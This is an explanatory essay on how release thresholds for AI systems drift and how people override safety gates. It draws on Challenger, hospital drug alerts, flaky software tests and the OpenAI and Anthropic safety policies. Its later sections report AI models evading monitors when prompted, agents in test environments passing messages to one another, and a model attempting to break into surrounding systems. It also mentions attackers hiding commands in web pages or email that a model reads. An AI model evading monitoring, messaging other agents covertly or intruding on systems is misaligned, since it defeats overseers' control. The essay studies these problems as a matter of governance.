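
### What no threshold can repair

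A higher threshold makes the gate stricter about the questions already in the test, but it doesn't add any that the test's writers missed. It also doesn't correct a judge that accepts wrong doses, because those replies count as successes at any threshold.

A pass rate also gives the same weight to an overcautious reply as to one that recommends an overdose. The pharmacy can score dangerous replies separately, but a pharmacist has to decide which replies are dangerous.

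Patients' questions change after the release, too. When a new medicine comes onto the market, or a shortage leads people to ask about substitutes, the old test no longer resembles the questions the chatbot gets. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect such a change, since it tests many models on one fixed set of questions.

The pharmacy can use more data to find out whether the true failure rate is 5 per cent or 2, but not to decide whether 2 per cent is low enough for advice about medicines. That depends on how bad the errors are, what patients would do without the chatbot, and how much risk the pharmacy is entitled to take on their behalf.

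## How thresholds and standards drift

The pharmacy may carefully decide that 95 per cent is safe enough, yet two years later its gate may pass versions it would once have blocked. This gradual loosening of a gate's requirements is called threshold creep. It can happen in four ways, each of which looks much like something a sensible company would do.

### Four ways to loosen a gate

Lowering the threshold is the easiest kind of drift to notice. If three versions in a row score 94 per cent, the pharmacy may move its threshold from 95 to 94 so that it can release something. But if pharmacists reread the failures and find that the LLM judge wrongly rejects one good reply in every hundred, a score of 94 indicates the quality the pharmacy had expected from a 95. It can then use the lower threshold until somebody repairs the judge, without lowering its standard.

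Engineers can also keep the threshold and change the test. If versions keep failing the children's questions, someone may call those questions unrepresentative and swap them for easier ones. Companies sometimes have to replace questions that have leaked or become less useful through reuse. To do this honestly, they should first run the same version on both tests. If it scores 93 per cent on the old questions and 97 on the new ones, the new test is easier and the threshold should rise.

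Exceptions tend to begin with a good reason. A version that scores 94.5 per cent, below the threshold, may correct a dangerous fault in the chatbot patients are using now, so holding it back would do more harm than releasing it. By the tenth exception, teams may be planning launches on the assumption that they will get one, and the threshold in practice is the last score that was approved. It helps to give every exception an expiry date and to keep count of them.

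The gate can also become less strict without anyone changing it. Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot order repeat prescriptions, but the 200 questions still test only what it tells people. The score stays at 96 per cent, though the chatbot can now do harm in new ways. This kind of drift is the hardest to trace afterwards, because nobody made a decision about the gate that a log could record. Leaving the test alone is fine when a change, such as a new typeface, doesn't affect what the test is meant to measure.

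### The O-rings

In January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings were meant to form a seal. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the rings, but kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She called the problem the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed.

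The design of the space shuttle's boosters allowed for no damage to their sealing rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned about 1.3 millimetres into one of the rings. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, looked for the cause and ran tests. A ring with nearly twice as much missing still held in the tests, and there was a second ring behind the damaged one, so the engineers classed the damage as an acceptable risk. This changed the standard from no erosion to erosion below a limit.

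Erosion returned in 1984. Because it stayed within the limit, the engineers took it as a sign that they understood the joint. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that soot had blown past the first ring in a joint. That April, a first ring failed to seal at all, and gas began to burn the second ring, the backup the engineers had relied on in their earlier reasoning. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

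Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally recorded a higher risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then counted as evidence at the next review. Nobody had to hide anything, because the engineers reported the damage to their superiors and the waiver was itself one of NASA's procedures. An auditor checking only whether NASA had followed its own process would have found little wrong.

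The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission into the Challenger accident, thought the engineers' safety margin was an illusion. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a warning, even if it went only a third of the way to failure.

The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below about 12°C, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. NASA managers objected that gas had also passed a ring on a warm day, and the engineers couldn't quantify the danger. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The discussion had concentrated on flights with ring damage. When the commission later included the flights without damage, the link to temperature was clear. All four launches below about 18°C had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

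*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's policy, used Challenger to argue that safety groups need a veto, since the engineers could only advise. A veto that night might well have saved the crew. It would have helped less in the previous four years, when the engineers themselves judged the damage acceptable. But in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that they could lose a flight and everyone on it. Vaughan's account is better at explaining why the organisation kept flying than what each person in it believed.

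### Shortcuts in hospitals

John Banja, a medical ethicist at Emory University, applied the idea to hospitals in *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery* (2010). Departures from procedure are smaller there and far more frequent. A nurse silences an alarm that has gone off falsely all night, or a doctor skips hand washing between two quick examinations, and the patient is nearly always fine.

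Banja gave seven reasons why such shortcuts last. Staff think the rule is stupid or slows them down. They don't know the rule, or they learned the shortcut from a colleague as the normal way to work. New equipment disrupts their habits. They break the rule for the patient's sake. They assume the rule exists for people less trustworthy than themselves. Those who notice the shortcuts are afraid to speak up. Managers tone down bad news before passing it on.

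Some of these reasons can be correct. If an alarm is usually wrong, the hospital should fix it. At NASA, officials changed the written standard through proper channels, whereas in the hospitals Banja describes, the written standard stays the same while practice moves away from it. A company that checks only its official threshold would miss the second kind of drift.

Later research supports the general picture. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A Qualitative Systematic Review on the Application of the Normalization of Deviance Phenomenon Within High-Risk Industries*, reviewed 33 papers and found the same themes recurring: pressure to produce, workplace culture, growing comfort with the risk and a lack of bad consequences. The review doesn't measure how often tolerated shortcuts end in accidents or how much harm they do.

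Lapses can have causes other than drift. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, analysed electronic records of hand washing by more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 American hospitals. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift and was better after longer breaks between shifts, which looks like fatigue. Exceptions that cluster late on Fridays at a software company are a different problem from exceptions that rise year after year.

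### Just under four hours

English emergency departments show how organisations behave close to a threshold. From the mid-2000s the government expected them to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. *Time Patients Spend in the Emergency Department* (Mason, Weber and colleagues, 2012) studied 735,588 visits to 15 departments. The share of patients who left in the last 20 minutes before the limit rose from 4.7 per cent in 2003 to 8.4 per cent in 2006. Medical need doesn't explain a rise in departures just before the limit, so staff were evidently working to meet the target.

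People can distort their work to meet a threshold and still do more good than they would have done without one. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) used the bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14 per cent, although it also led doctors to admit more patients to wards.

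The government also lowered the target from 98 to 95 per cent in 2010, after doctors had argued that 98 left too little room for patients who needed longer. Hospitals last met the 95 per cent standard in July 2015. It remained the official standard, but in 2023 the health service set an interim goal of 76 per cent. That goal may have been realistic after years of failure, but once managers plan for 76 per cent, the official standard no longer has much effect on their decisions.

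A developer can look for the same pattern in its own records. If the pharmacy's released versions cluster at 190 and 191 out of 200, with hardly any at 188 or 189, someone should find out how the near misses became passes. Engineers may have fixed two replies, which is what the gate is for, or they may have persuaded a colleague to re-mark them.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, changed several parts of its test for releasing a model. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The new version has no medium level, and it allows OpenAI to release a model at the High level if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its practical work, and that rerunning capability tests on a model with its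 safeguards switched on was a flawed way to judge those safeguards. Both reasons are plausible, but release now depends on somebody's view of what is sufficient rather than on a rating.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the original risk categories. It now tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It would handle political manipulation through rules for users and investigations of misuse.

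This reason is coherent, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a propaganda campaign. However, OpenAI introduced the criteria and removed persuasion in the same document, so the criteria weren't an independent test of whether persuasion belonged there. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it listed "harmful manipulation" in the governance framework it wrote for regulators. It set graded tiers for the other risks in that document but none for this one, and called its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing before it. That may be true of influence operations, which depend on who is running the accounts, but relying on monitoring leaves persuasion without a score that could stop a release.

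The clause about rivals attracted more attention. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that field. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

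This clause addresses a real problem, since guarding a model that plans cyberattacks protects fewer people once anyone can download a similar one without safeguards. The conditions are also stricter than some of the coverage suggested. But for most of them, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the least careful company determines how far standards can fall. If several developers adopted the same clause, one reckless release could loosen all their standards, and each could truthfully report that it was still safer than the worst. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's release.

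### A sentence with two readings

A standard can also loosen through interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. At that level the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them, breaking a new California law that requires developers to follow their own safety policies.

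OpenAI denied the violation. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. It believed this model couldn't, based on indirect tests and its staff's judgement, but accepted that it had no definitive test.

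The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's description of the risk, not in its list of safeguards. OpenAI also accepts lack of autonomy as an argument in a report on such safeguards, so it could have made the same case by writing that report. Ambiguous rules need clarifying, but OpenAI clarified this one in the safety report for the model whose release depended on it.

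### Astra and the Critical level

The 2025 framework was strictest about the Critical level. If a model reached that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified any, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Astra got there before the update. After OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, events moved quickly:

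| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold; promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
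| 28 September | Was still writing a framework to codify the new practices |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The old text required it to specify standards, not to publish a new edition, and the standards it introduced were demanding. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all the model's tool use, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored, an overhead few companies would choose to take on while loosening a standard.

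But OpenAI paused only the work that fell short and continued smaller training runs, so it did not halt development in the ordinary sense. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so that pause is poor evidence that the Critical rule worked. The campaign group Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of writing standards beforehand, as envisaged in the framework.

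That criticism seems right, and it affects how to read the evidence for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had published no score that a Critical model had to reach. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether 91.5 per cent was a pass, or whether 85 per cent would also have passed.

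OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its safeguards for release, but it judged the risk acceptable because Astra otherwise broke fewer safety restrictions. The company deserves credit for publishing the result. A standard fixed in advance could have specified how much loss of monitorability was unacceptable.

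The promise to stop has also weakened in later documents. Not For Private Gain points out that the duty to stop development at the Critical level is missing from the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators, the one that exposes it to penalties in California. In a policy post written after the Astra safeguards were in place, OpenAI promised to "slow or stop" systems it could not sufficiently safeguard when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. The 2025 text had made the halt automatic until standards existed, but under the newer wording someone must first decide that the risk is unacceptable.

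### Anthropic's tripwire

Anthropic made a similar move more openly in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company publishes regular risk reports instead, some with outside review.

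One of Anthropic's reasons, the ambiguity of its capability levels, is something a developer could only discover by trying to use them. But Anthropic could already have made the argument about competitors and missing regulation in 2023, when it made the promise. The main change since then was that the promise had become harder to keep. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

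In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic stated that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may well be correct, but an outsider has to assess the whole report's argument to check it, whereas the old policy at least named a threshold that a model had or hadn't crossed.

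An earlier, much smaller revision looks worse. Anthropic's security standard for its third level, ASL-3, had covered theft of a model by the company's own employees. In mid-May 2025, Anthropic excluded employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. About a week later, it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for quietly weakening the standard at the last minute to meet it. The exclusion may be defensible because stopping a determined insider is extremely hard, but it was just as hard a year earlier.

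### "It worked last time"

In all these cases somebody edited a document. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, is more concerned with drift that happens without any edits. His *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) applies Vaughan's idea to companies that let language models take consequential actions. These companies know that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker has hidden commands in a web page or email it reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they give it more access and drop human checks. Rehberger argues that they mistake a lack of successful attacks for security.

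His essay is an argument with examples, so it can't show how common this is. The parallel with NASA is also loose, since many companies never set a standard for their AI agents and so have nothing to deviate from.

The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in fit Vaughan's sequence better. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, a team at the company noticed in May that agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the evaluations three days later, after a patch. An employee later acknowledged that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Staff treated each sign as a fault to repair and went on testing, but they may have done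 so because they did not understand what they were seeing, not because they had grown used to it.

### Telling drift from learning

The simplest check is whether each revision makes release easier or harder. A developer that is learning from experience should sometimes find that its test was too lenient, so a long run of revisions that all make release easier is suspicious. Each change should be counted separately, because one overall verdict can mislead. In the Astra case, OpenAI's safeguards became much stricter than those for earlier models, while its commitment to halt became weaker in practice.

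A change to a threshold or standard is easier to trust when it is made before anyone has tested the next model than when it is made after that model has failed, or a week before it needs to pass. Other coincidences of timing mean less. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that OpenAI published its 2025 framework shortly after a journalist asked for comment on that departure, but rewriting such a document takes longer than an afternoon, so the request probably didn't prompt the revision.

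A reason for a change is more convincing if it would have led to the same change had the result gone the other way. For example, the pharmacy should repair a judge that rejects good replies even when that judge has passed the latest version. "We have flown with this damage before" fails this test, because NASA could say it only after flights that had ended well. A competitor's behaviour also fails the test. It may be a good reason to accept more risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk has fallen.

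It also matters who can change the policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy among the features that developers' policies share. Whoever controls the updates can remove the conditions for halting. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but company leadership approves them and also decides whether to release a model.

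A company can reduce this conflict with little effort. The pharmacy could delay any new threshold until the version after next and require a signature from someone with no stake in the launch. It could also run the old gate and the proposed one on its last 20 versions. If the new gate would have released four that the old one blocked, a pharmacist can read the failures in those four and decide whether blocking them was a mistake.

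## What people do when a gate blocks them

Revising a threshold takes time, and an engineer whose release is blocked usually wants something quicker. They may override the gate, run it again until it passes, or find a way to skip it. Hospitals have studied this kind of behaviour closely, because prescribing software has been interrupting doctors for more than 20 years.

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's record and a database of known dangers. It shows a warning if the dose looks too high, the patient is allergic to the drug, or the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. In many systems the warning acts as a gate, because the prescription waits until the doctor responds, but the doctor can override it with a click.

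### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors at a Rotterdam hospital complained that their prescribing software produced too many useless alerts, and admitted that they often overrode them unread (Van der Sijs, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2009). Van der Sijs, who was in charge of the software, reviewed 17 papers with three colleagues to find out how common such overriding was. Their review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), reported that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts.

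The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which alerts take up so much of doctors' time and energy that they ignore the important ones along with the rest. In one survey in the review, 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. At one hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 per cent in five years.

But doctors override some kinds of alert more often than others. At another hospital in the review, they overrode 85 per cent of the most serious drug interaction alerts but only 27 per cent of the most serious overdose alerts.

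Override rates have stayed high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46 to 96 per cent. In a more recent paper, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts.

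Repetition seems to make overrides more likely. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, and found that each further alert raised the chance of an override. Fatigue may explain this, but the software also warned about repeat prescriptions, and a doctor whose patient has already taken the painkiller without trouble has a good reason to ignore the warning.

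### Whether the doctors were right

Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, both by Nanji and colleagues, asked whether a doctor who overrode an alert had been right to do so. Reviewers read patients' charts and judged samples of overrides against written criteria. They considered about half of the overrides in outpatient clinics appropriate, and about 60 per cent of those in hospital. The averages hide large differences between types of alert:

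| Reason for the alert | Outpatient alerts overridden | Outpatient overrides judged appropriate | Hospital overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Same or similar drug already prescribed | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| Patient's weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 2% |

In the clinics, doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would see one problem, but it needs to fix the allergy alerts and get doctors to take the kidney alerts seriously.

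Many allergy alerts are wrong because the record is out of date or the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. Other alerts appear in the wrong setting. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to remind hospital doctors to check a new patient's home medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A careful outpatient clinician would override that alert every time.

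Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with each other, so the range probably reflects differences between studies in the criteria and the alerts. Doctors commonly gave "will monitor" as their reason for overriding an alert, but Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed they did.

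Inappropriate overrides can be dangerous. In one intensive care study in the same review, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. If the reviewers could see from the chart what happened to the patient, hindsight may have widened that gap.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. If doctors override 90 per cent of 1,000 alerts, they still reconsider 100 prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The benefit was less consistent in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56), and most of the research was poor quality.

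### A block that was hard to get past

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or requires a third party to override it. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought an alert close to a hard stop would work better than a warning doctors could dismiss. He and his colleagues tested one in a randomised trial published in 2010.

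The trial studied the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The trial randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, into two groups at two Philadelphia hospitals.

HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that when a clinician in the first group ordered both drugs together, or one for a patient already taking the other, the software displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could get past this block by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. The second group had the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to query the combination.

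The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the block, 111 of 194 alerts were successful (57.2 per cent), compared with 20 of 148 in the other group (13.5 per cent). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were about 88 per cent lower with the block (odds ratio 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

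But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. The board had first rejected the study for the opposite reason, believing the block was so obviously better that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical.

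Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says that none of the four patients came to harm, and Bell and colleagues also say the delays had no detrimental outcome. But Strom told HealthExec that the block had "later caused harm". Either way, going three days without a necessary antibiotic or blood thinner is a serious risk.

If clinicians with the block had behaved like those without it, they would have dropped about 26 of their 194 orders. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 more, and caused one serious delay for every 21 of these. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure.

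The ten-minute limit may also make the block look more effective than it was. Some clinicians may have reordered the drug later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, because many doctors who had accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug. And if a pharmacist took more than ten minutes to call, the trial would have missed any order the call changed in the comparison group.

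Even so, this is the clearest evidence of the harm a block can do when people can't easily override it. Strom's team provided two ways round the block, one of them a telephone call, yet four patients still went without treatment. A company can't assume that its emergency route works just because it has one. The online pharmacy would be in much the same position as the Philadelphia hospitals if its gate blocked a version that corrected a dangerous dose.

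### Tests that fail at random

Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, are software engineers' version of the useless alert. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5 per cent of the company's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16 per cent of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a test that had been passing began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84 per cent of the time.

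A typical Google project had about 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass. At a flaky rate of 1.5 per cent, about 15 would fail on an average run even if the code were perfect. Micco wrote that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and learned later that it was real.

Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. GitHub Actions is a widely used continuous integration service, and a build is one run of its checks. Developers reran 52,610 builds, and 68 per cent of these were flaky, meaning that at least one check both passed and failed on the same code. These flaky builds were under 1 per cent of all builds, since developers mostly rerun the ones they have reason to doubt. The median wait for a final result was two hours for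 rerun builds, compared with two minutes for builds that ran only once. More than 10,000 of the flaky builds needed at least two reruns before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Red?*, examined 30.9 million runs on the main branches of almost 44,000 projects between February and September 2026. One run in ten failed, and 42 per cent of the streaks of consecutive failures ended without any change to the project's files. In a sample of 100 streaks, those that ended this way most often came from network trouble or a fault in an outside service. An engineer who retries after a failure is therefore often doing the sensible thing.

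Teams also keep working while a check is failing. Of the streaks with more than one failed run, three in five included new changes made before the check recovered. Some of those changes were probably attempted fixes. However, Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues cite an earlier study of 27 projects, four of which had let the same test fail through several changes in a row, and those changes were rarely bug fixes.

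Rerunning doesn't help with every false block. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) separates flaky failures from genuine ones unrelated to the change under test. If a colleague has broken a shared component, every engineer's change may fail until somebody repairs it. Flaky tests also tend to fail together. In *Systemic Flakiness* (2025), 75 per cent of flaky tests failed as part of a cluster with a shared cause, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. One repair may therefore remove a dozen false blocks.

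### Rerunning, skipping and forcing

Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a test fails by chance 10 per cent of the time, this cuts false blocks to 0.1 per cent (0.1³). Micco considered the approach far from perfect because a 15-minute test then takes 45 minutes to detect a real fault, and developers have less reason to fix the flaky test.

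The rule is much riskier for a language model, because the randomness may come from the product rather than the test. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous dose half the time when a parent asks a certain question. It will fail three times in a row only one time in eight (0.5³), so the gate will usually let it through.

Checks can also fail to run without anyone deciding to skip them. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed a version although one part of the gate had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of its eight. The software looked only for violations, so checks that never ran did not block the release. This continued through two weeks of successful builds. Jeon added a third result, "unable to determine", which turned the silent passes into failures. That is the right correction, but it also blocks engineers more often for reasons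 unrelated to their own work, so somebody must repair the missing checks quickly.

An engineer with enough authority can also force a merge, which adds a change to the shared program despite a failed or missing check. Neither Ge and Zhang nor Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues counted forced merges, so their figures on failures and reruns don't show how often this happens.

### How false blocks hide true ones

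Suppose the pharmacy's engineers submit 1,000 changes in a year, and 20 of them contain a serious fault. The gate blocks 90 per cent of the faulty changes, but it also blocks 10 per cent of the harmless ones, for example because a test timed out:

| | Serious fault | No serious fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Passed | 2 | 882 | 884 |

The probability that a blocked change is really faulty is:

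P(fault | block) = 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 0.16

The gate detects nine faults in ten, but 84 per cent of its blocks are false. Faulty changes are rare, so even if the gate wrongly blocks only a modest share of sound changes, false blocks far outnumber true ones. An engineer may force five or six changes through before one of them causes trouble, and by then overriding the gate has become a habit.

If the engineers investigate only half of the blocks, chosen more or less at random, and force the rest through, they catch nine faulty changes instead of 18. Suppose the pharmacy replaces the gate with one that detects only 70 per cent of faults but blocks only 1 per cent of harmless changes. In a year, the new gate blocks 14 faulty changes and about ten harmless ones. The engineers now have only about 24 blocks to investigate, and more than half are for faulty changes. If they investigate them all, they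 catch 14 faulty changes, compared with nine under the old gate.

People may not ignore blocks at random. The hospital doctors, for example, took overdose alerts more seriously than interaction alerts. A company can help its engineers make similar distinctions by separating reliable tests from unreliable ones, so that a failed question about children's doses doesn't appear in the same list as 15 timeouts.

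### Designing the override

A gate will always block some things wrongly, so it needs an override, and the company has to decide how difficult the override should be to use. An effortless override does the least harm when the gate is wrong, but doctors who had this kind of override used it on up to 96 per cent of alerts.

The evidence on whether asking for a reason helps is discouraging. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Requiring a response made no detectable difference. Clinicians who had to respond dropped the order 25 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw an ordinary passive alert.

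A typed reason may still be useful afterwards because it gives a reviewer something to check, but many of the doctors in Poly and colleagues' review chose "other" and left the text box blank. The pharmacy could reject blank boxes, but doctors would probably then mark a lot of overrides "urgent".

Requiring a second signature makes an override harder, because the person who wants the release has to persuade somebody else. The closest test is the Philadelphia block, where one way to get past it was to call the pharmacist. The block changed far more orders than the alert that only required a response, although the two trials involved different drugs. A second signature also causes delay. On GitHub, a project's maintainer must approve a newcomer's change before the automated checks will run, and Ge and Zhang found that approval took a median of 1.5 hours but an average of 20, because some people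 waited a very long time. A company that requires a second signature therefore needs someone on duty who can give it, including at night.

An override can also expire, which helps stop exceptions from becoming the norm. The pharmacy might release a blocked version for two weeks, after which it must repair the fault, go back to the old version or apply for another override. Google's software quarantines very flaky tests by removing them from the gate and asks the developers to repair them, but Micco warned that a quarantined test could hide a real bug. An expiry date would return the test to the gate even if nobody had repaired it. Neither of Strom's trials tested expiring overrides, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

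Nanji and colleagues reviewed overrides afterwards as research, and a company could do the same routinely. Each month, a pharmacist who had no part in the releases could judge a sample of the overrides. If most were justified, the company should repair the gate; otherwise, it should make that kind of block harder to override.

Removing bad alerts is the remedy with the best trial evidence. In a Dutch trial by Bakker and colleagues, included in Bell and colleagues' review, nine intensive care units switched in random order to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Use of those combinations fell by 12 per cent (confidence interval 5 to 18) after adjustment. The evidence is weaker for requiring justifications and for software that learns which alerts to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes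 that single-site studies have shown only that these are feasible.

### Overrides at AI developers

Hospitals have published override rates for more than two decades, but AI developers do not appear to publish theirs. It isn't publicly known how often a leading developer's model fails a safety gate, how often the developer releases it anyway, or how often the developer holds back a model that passed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states who may accept the remaining risk, but not how many times anyone has done so.

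Some cases become public, such as the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but nobody can calculate a rate from those cases alone. The testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay is closer to a count, but it doesn't include how many releases the committee considered.

Developers could probably produce the figures easily, since release software tends to record who forced a version through. But an override rate alone would be hard to interpret. A developer with no overrides might be very disciplined, or its gate might be too lenient to block anything, or its engineers might rerun the test until it passes. A developer that overrides 40 per cent of its blocks might be reckless, or its gate might be as unreliable as the hospitals' allergy alerts. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would also need to know how often the gate blocks, how many attempts each version had, and what an independent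 reviewer thought of a sample of the overrides.

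## Who answers for a release that the tests have passed

AI developers may not publish override rates, but two decisions at OpenAI are fairly well documented. In April 2025 the company released an update despite doubts among its testers, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it cancelled a major model after poor test results.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

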